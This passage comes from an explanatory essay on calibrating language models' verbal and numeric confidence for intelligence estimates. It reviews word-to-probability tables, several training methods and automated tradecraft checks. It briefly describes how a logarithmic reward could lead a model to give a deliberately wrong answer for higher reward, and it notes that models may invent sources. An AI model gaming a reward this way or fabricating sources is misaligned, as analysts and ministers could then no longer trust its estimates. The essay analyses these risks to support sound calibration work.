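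This method removes the errors models make in choosing words, which were large for most of the models that Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested. It adds little error, since rounding to the US scale reduced most forecasters' accuracy by less than 1%. But the words are still wrong when the model's numbers are wrong. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o's stated confidence was off by 5 points on school mathematics and by 31 points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong. The same table would therefore have produced dependable words for the mathematics but misleading ones for TruthfulQA.

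The number also depends on how the analyst words the question. In Meyer and colleagues' trivia test, rewording typically shifted the number by 4 to 8 points. A shift of that size would leave 67% in the band for "likely" but could push 78% into "very likely". Asking in several ways and averaging the answers would help.

A long estimate is harder to handle because it may contain dozens of claims, and an analyst will probably turn only the key judgments into questions. The other claims would still have the model's own "probably" and "may".

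### Refitting what the words mean

Another method lets the model write as it likes and works out what probabilities its words should be taken to mean. Duan, Liu and colleagues developed one version, called VOCAL, in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*. They began by compiling a table from four earlier publications of the probabilities people associate with 115 phrases, from "impossible" (0%) to "definite" (99%). The average phrase has 336 ratings, but some have only 27.

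In the table, "certain" (96%) ranks above "absolutely certain" (92%), probably because different people rated them. Eleven of the phrases are also terms on the US scale, and five of those have values outside their official bands: "remote" (7%), "improbable" (14.5%), "unlikely" (19.8%), "nearly certain" (89.5%) and "almost certain" (92%).

Duan and colleagues had models answer questions using phrases from the list, and scored each answer by the average value of its phrases. With these human values, the scores usually distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than chance, but for GPT-4o on school mathematics, the area under the curve was 0.41, worse than guessing.

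VOCAL replaces the human values with ones fitted to the model's record. Let $z_n$ be 1 if answer $n$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, let $c_i$ be the value of phrase $i$, and let $\bar{c}_n$ be the average value of the phrases in answer $n$. VOCAL looks for the values that minimize

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\Big[z_n \log \bar{c}_n + (1-z_n)\log(1-\bar{c}_n)\Big] + \gamma \sum_{i,j} W_{ij}(c_i - c_j)^2$$

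If each answer contains one phrase, the first part is smallest when each phrase's value equals the share of answers containing it that were right. The second part helps with rare phrases by pulling the values of similar phrases together, where $W_{ij}$ is their similarity and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the pull. The similarity measure is crude, since it appears to count shared three-letter sequences. "Unlikely" contains every such sequence in "likely", so the method slightly pulls the values of these opposites together.

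After fitting on 300 questions from each set, the area under the curve for GPT-4o on school mathematics rose to about 0.6. VOCAL also beat two measures based on token probabilities in five of six comparisons. A standard correction reduced GPT-4o's average calibration error across three sets of questions from 13 points to 3. The same correction brought six competing methods down to between 4 and 6 points, so much of the improvement came from the correction.

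The fitted values themselves are often absurd. The table compares some of them with the human values.

| Phrase | People | GPT-4o, science | GPT-3.5 Turbo, science | GPT-3.5 Turbo, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 92% | 68% | 88% | not listed |
| Very likely | 85% | 36% | not listed | not listed |
| Likely | 66% | 0% | not listed | 99.7% |
| I think | 63% | 71% | 72% | 91% |
| Not completely confident | not listed | not listed | 76% | 0.3% |

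GPT-4o was surely right some of the times it used "likely". The medical table spreads 300 questions over 40 phrases, so many of these values probably rest on only a few answers each. Some of the phrases, such as "choice" and "important", do not express uncertainty. The values also change with the subject, as with "not completely confident".

An agency would have to fit far fewer words to many more cases. Sending ministers a new dictionary for every model and topic would still be impractical, but software could translate the words instead. If a model's "very likely" has come true 70% of the time, the software could replace it with "likely" from the official scale. Translation doesn't help when a model uses the same words for its right and wrong answers. For example, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it was "fairly confident" about a patient's illness and called its explanation "most likely", but the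 answer was wrong.

### Fitting words and reasons together

*IDEA* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also converts a model's words into numbers, but without using any outcomes. The model first lists yes-or-no factors that matter to a decision. For the brigades, these might be whether a source has seen the order, whether trains have gathered near the barracks, and whether State A has carried out such orders before. The model then reads up to 256 combinations of answers and rates each one with one of seven phrases, from "very unlikely" to "very likely".

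The method finds a value for each word and a formula that predicts the probability from the factors. Each would be easy to fit if the other were known, so the software fits them in repeated rounds. Suppose the formula gives 60% for a combination of factors that the model rated "likely", and "likely" currently stands for 80%. The software takes the average, 70%, as its working estimate. It does this for every combination, then refits both the formula and the word values to the working estimates. It repeats these steps until the results settle.

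With the model Qwen3 32B, this method chose the right outcome in 78.6% of cases across five sets of questions, compared with 71.8% for a version that used fixed word values from earlier research. Two smaller models gained about 3 to 4 percentage points. Learned values can therefore work better than fixed ones, but the paper has weak grounds for calling the resulting probabilities "calibrated". The fitting makes the model's words consistent with its own pattern of judgments, and the main test checked whether the probabilities ranked pairs of cases as people did. Neither step shows that events given a 70% probability happen 70% of the time.

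More importantly for intelligence, the formula also lets an analyst set a factor's weight to zero and get a new estimate at once if, for example, the human source turns out to be a fabricator. In He and colleagues' experiment, telling a model in words to ignore a factor removed only 6% to 43% of that factor's influence.

The formula cannot account for a factor that nobody listed. In one case, it gave a stock an 81% chance of rising because every listed factor was favorable. The list left out bearish signals from the options market, and the stock fell. The formula's estimate about the brigades will have the same kind of flaw if nobody lists the possibility that State A is planting reports.

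### Training on the model's own disagreements

Training can change the hedges a model uses when it isn't asked for a number. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) trained models to express uncertainty faithfully, meaning that their hedges match how consistently they answer. The model answers each question ten times. For each answer, software estimates the share of the other answers that do not contradict it, then looks up a hedge for that share in a fixed table. A share between 55% and 70% gets "likely", and a share above 90% gets "certain". Another model rewrites the answer to include the hedge, and the original model then trains on the rewritten answers.

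This method raised the faithfulness score of OLMo 2 13B from 0.52 to 0.78, where unrelated wording scores 0.5. Telling the model to hedge raised it only to 0.58. The score also improved on two other sets of factual questions, and accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 points. The method also works with other hedging phrases, so an agency could presumably use the terms and bands of the US scale.

Some hedges match the model's confidence but still read oddly. One model was asked who directed *Two of Us* and had little confidence in its answer, so it wrote, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director." This sounds like a denial to a reader who wanted a name.

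A faithful hedge can also be wrong, because the method doesn't involve checking whether answers are true. A model that repeats the same mistake ten times is trained to call it "certain". This problem could be worse for forecasts. Jang and colleagues' results suggest that a model might predict a troop movement in all ten drafts even when its stated probability would be 70%, and it would then be trained to write "certain". For forecasts, it would be safer to choose the hedge from a stated probability that someone has checked against outcomes.

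### Training on right and wrong answers

ConfTuner uses outcomes. The model answers a question and then writes a confidence from 0 to 100%. Before the software picks one of these numbers, the model has a token probability for each of them. If $q_i$ is the probability of writing $i$%, and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, training minimizes

$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i \left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

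The loss is the Brier score averaged over the numbers the model might write, weighted by how likely it is to write each one. Suppose the answer is wrong and the model is equally likely to write 90% or 50%. The loss is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.53. If the model were sure to write 10%, the loss would be 0.01. Li and colleagues prove that the best strategy over many questions is always to write the available number closest to the true chance of being right.

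Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, put a similar term into the training that makes models reason. From the usual reward of 1 or 0, they subtract the squared gap between the stated probability and the result. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right and the model states $q$, then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{expected reward} &= p\,[1-(1-q)^2] + (1-p)\,[0-q^2] \\
&= p - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2 \\
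&= p^2 - (q-p)^2
\end{aligned}$$

The stated probability $q$ appears only in the last term, which is zero when $q = p$ and lowers the expected reward otherwise. For the brigade estimate, where $p$ is 0.67, the expected reward is 0.45 if the model states 67% and 0.37 if it states 95%. A model that states $q = p$ has an expected reward of $p^2$, which is higher for answers that are more likely to be right, so the new term gives it no incentive to choose a worse answer.

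Not every scoring rule has this second property. With a logarithmic penalty, a model with a 50% chance of being right would have an expected reward of −0.19 if it reported 50% confidence. It would get a higher reward, 0, by giving an answer certain to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained a version of Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed none, one or both of the two paragraphs needed to answer each question, so the model had to detect when evidence was missing, as an analyst must. With the usual reward, the model answered 63.0% of questions correctly and had a calibration error of 37 points. With the added term, it answered 62.1% correctly and the error was 3 points. Asking the conventionally trained model to first analyze its uncertainty reduced the error only to 34 points, so most of the improvement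 came from the change in reward.

The next table shows calibration errors, in percentage points, before and after training with these two methods. All four models trained on HotpotQA questions. The last two columns average the results on other datasets, and the two papers used different ones.

| Method and model | HotpotQA, before | HotpotQA, after | Other questions, before | Other questions, after |
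|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConfTuner, Llama 3.1 8B | 48 | 4 | 23 | 13 |
| ConfTuner, Ministral 8B | 68 | 10 | 38 | 21 |
| ConfTuner, Qwen2.5 7B | 63 | 42 | 31 | 25 |
| Brier reward, Qwen2.5 7B | 53 | 3 | 40 | 21 |

The gains on familiar questions are mostly impressive, but an error of 21 points on unfamiliar ones is still large. It could turn a 67% judgment into 46% or 88%, which correspond to two different words on the US scale. Ordinary reward training did worse, raising the error on unfamiliar questions from 40 points to 46.

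ConfTuner's training with numbers also improved the calibration of the model's words on average. Li and colleagues told the trained Llama model to express its uncertainty while answering, and it wrote phrases such as "I'm fairly certain". When GPT-4o converted this wording to percentages, the average calibration error was 15 points, compared with 19 for the untrained model. The gain was modest, and on one of the five sets of questions the training made the wording less well calibrated.

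An agency can train a smaller model to assess the answers of a commercial model that it cannot retrain because the weights are secret. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained with ConfTuner rated GPT-4o's answers with an average error of 10 points, compared with 16 points when GPT-4o rated its own answers.

### Training on whole texts

An intelligence estimate contains many claims, and a reader may use it to answer questions the writer did not foresee. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines a text as calibrated if people who read it then make calibrated forecasts about related questions.

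One method trains Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023, in two steps. First, the model wrote many paragraphs on the same topic, and another model summarized them with statements of confidence. If 90% of the paragraphs named the same band, the summary might give that band as the answer with 90% confidence. Llama then learned to write such summaries directly. In the second step, a program standing in for the reader used each new paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers to a trivia question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the program assigned to the right answer. A paragraph that led it to assign 90% received a reward of −0.11, and one that led it to assign 1% received −4.6. The model can't raise this reward by writing a deliberately wrong paragraph, because that lowers the probability assigned to the right answer.

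Forecasts based on the trained model's paragraphs were much better calibrated than forecasts based on paragraphs from a version trained only to be factual, and about as accurate. This held for both human and simulated readers. The training also transferred to science and medical questions and to short biographies, which the model was not trained on. The model's calibration was comparable to GPT-4's, although it had far less factual knowledge.

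The readers were told to ignore what they already knew, whereas a minister would use that knowledge. The biographies also show the limits of hedging. In one, the model was "uncertain" whether the racing-car designer Rory Byrne came from Ireland or Scotland, but he is South African.

### Whether the training would carry over to intelligence

Some recent work gives a reason to expect that calibration training will transfer. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) finds that the training mostly sharpens a signal the model already has, and lowers its confidence in wrong answers without harming its reasoning. This fits with Kumaran and colleagues' finding that Gemma 3 has an internal confidence signal. A model that has learned to report such a signal on trivia questions could report it on other facts too.

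The signal probably reflects whether the model has learned an answer. No model can have learned whether State A will move its brigades next month, so a forecast requires weighing evidence and past frequencies. None of these training experiments used forecasts, secret reports or deceptive sources. Calibration training on trivia will therefore probably help more with Kent's question about the airfield's purpose than with his question about its future.

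The agency could instead use its own past questions to train the model. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) notes that when the right answers are known, a developer can apply a scoring rule directly and avoid the random variation that reinforcement learning adds. But the questions would need to be about events that happened after the model's original training data ended.

Researchers are still changing these methods. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning as well as the confidence it states at the end. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) drops stated confidence because it can be unstable, and trains the model so that agreement in meaning among its answers better predicts their accuracy.

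### Checks on the draft

An office that cannot retrain its model can print the probability next to the word, as in "State A will likely (about 65%) move two brigades." The number is specific to this judgment, while "likely" covers anything from 55% to 80%.

The usual objection is that readers will trust a precise figure too much, which is a reasonable concern when the figure comes from a computer. "67%" looks like a measurement, but a slightly different question might have produced 61%. Rounding to the nearest 5% removes some of this false precision and adds at most 0.025², or about 0.0006, to the expected Brier score. The draft can also say that a model produced the estimate and that it rests on one source.

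A number also lets the office keep a scored record. The office would save each probability with the word, the files and the version of the model, and someone outside the office would later decide what happened. If judgments that use a word come true 70% of the time, the office needs roughly 320 resolved judgments to estimate that rate within about 5 points. Developers often replace their models before an office could collect that many, and a new version may use the word differently.

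Other checks do not depend on outcomes. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, the intelligence staff of the US Air Force's 55th Wing ask researchers how to verify that a model's output meets the standards of Directive 203, including objectivity, independence from politics and traceability to sources. They point out that a model can give different outputs for the same input and may invent its sources. They say nobody would trust a human analyst who did this.

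Software could do part of this work. The checks below are possible answers to the unit's question, with the errors each would miss.

| Standard | Automatic check | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood terms from one set | Flag other terms, such as "may well" or "possible" | A permitted word that is too strong |
| Likelihood and confidence in separate sentences | Flag sentences that contain both | A confidence level without a good reason |
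| Traceable sources | Confirm that each cited report is in the file | A real report that does not support the claim |
| Independence from policy preferences | Rerun the file with neutral and slanted requests | A bias that affects every run equally |

A person who has read the file has to check for the errors in the last column. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) took this approach with threat intelligence reports drafted by models, using criteria from human experts. According to *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of the field, the analysts judged whether the stated confidence was appropriate as well as whether the facts were right. No model met the standard for operational use. The survey also notes that the benchmark came from a single organization, which did not publish its expert criteria in full, so another agency might have reached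 a different verdict.

### When the outcome never arrives

Few intelligence judgments ever have a clear outcome, which is the hardest objection to any method that uses outcomes. Those that do tend to be short-term and precisely worded, so a model could have a good record on them and still be overconfident about the rest.

An office can get more outcomes by asking the model smaller questions. Along with the chance of an invasion, the model could estimate the chance that satellite images will show loaded rail cars at the barracks within a week, or that State A will cancel leave for its officers. Such questions resolve quickly and use the same files and sources. If the model is badly overconfident about rail cars, the office should not assume it is well calibrated about an invasion. Good calibration on rail cars is weaker evidence about its invasion estimates, because State A may hide a decision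 to invade better than it hides train movements.

This objection does not affect fixed-table conversion, since software can check that "likely" is paired with a number between 55% and 80% even if no one learns what happened. For judgments that never resolve, an analyst can also remove the only human source from the file and ask the model again. If the estimate stays at 67%, it did not depend on that source.
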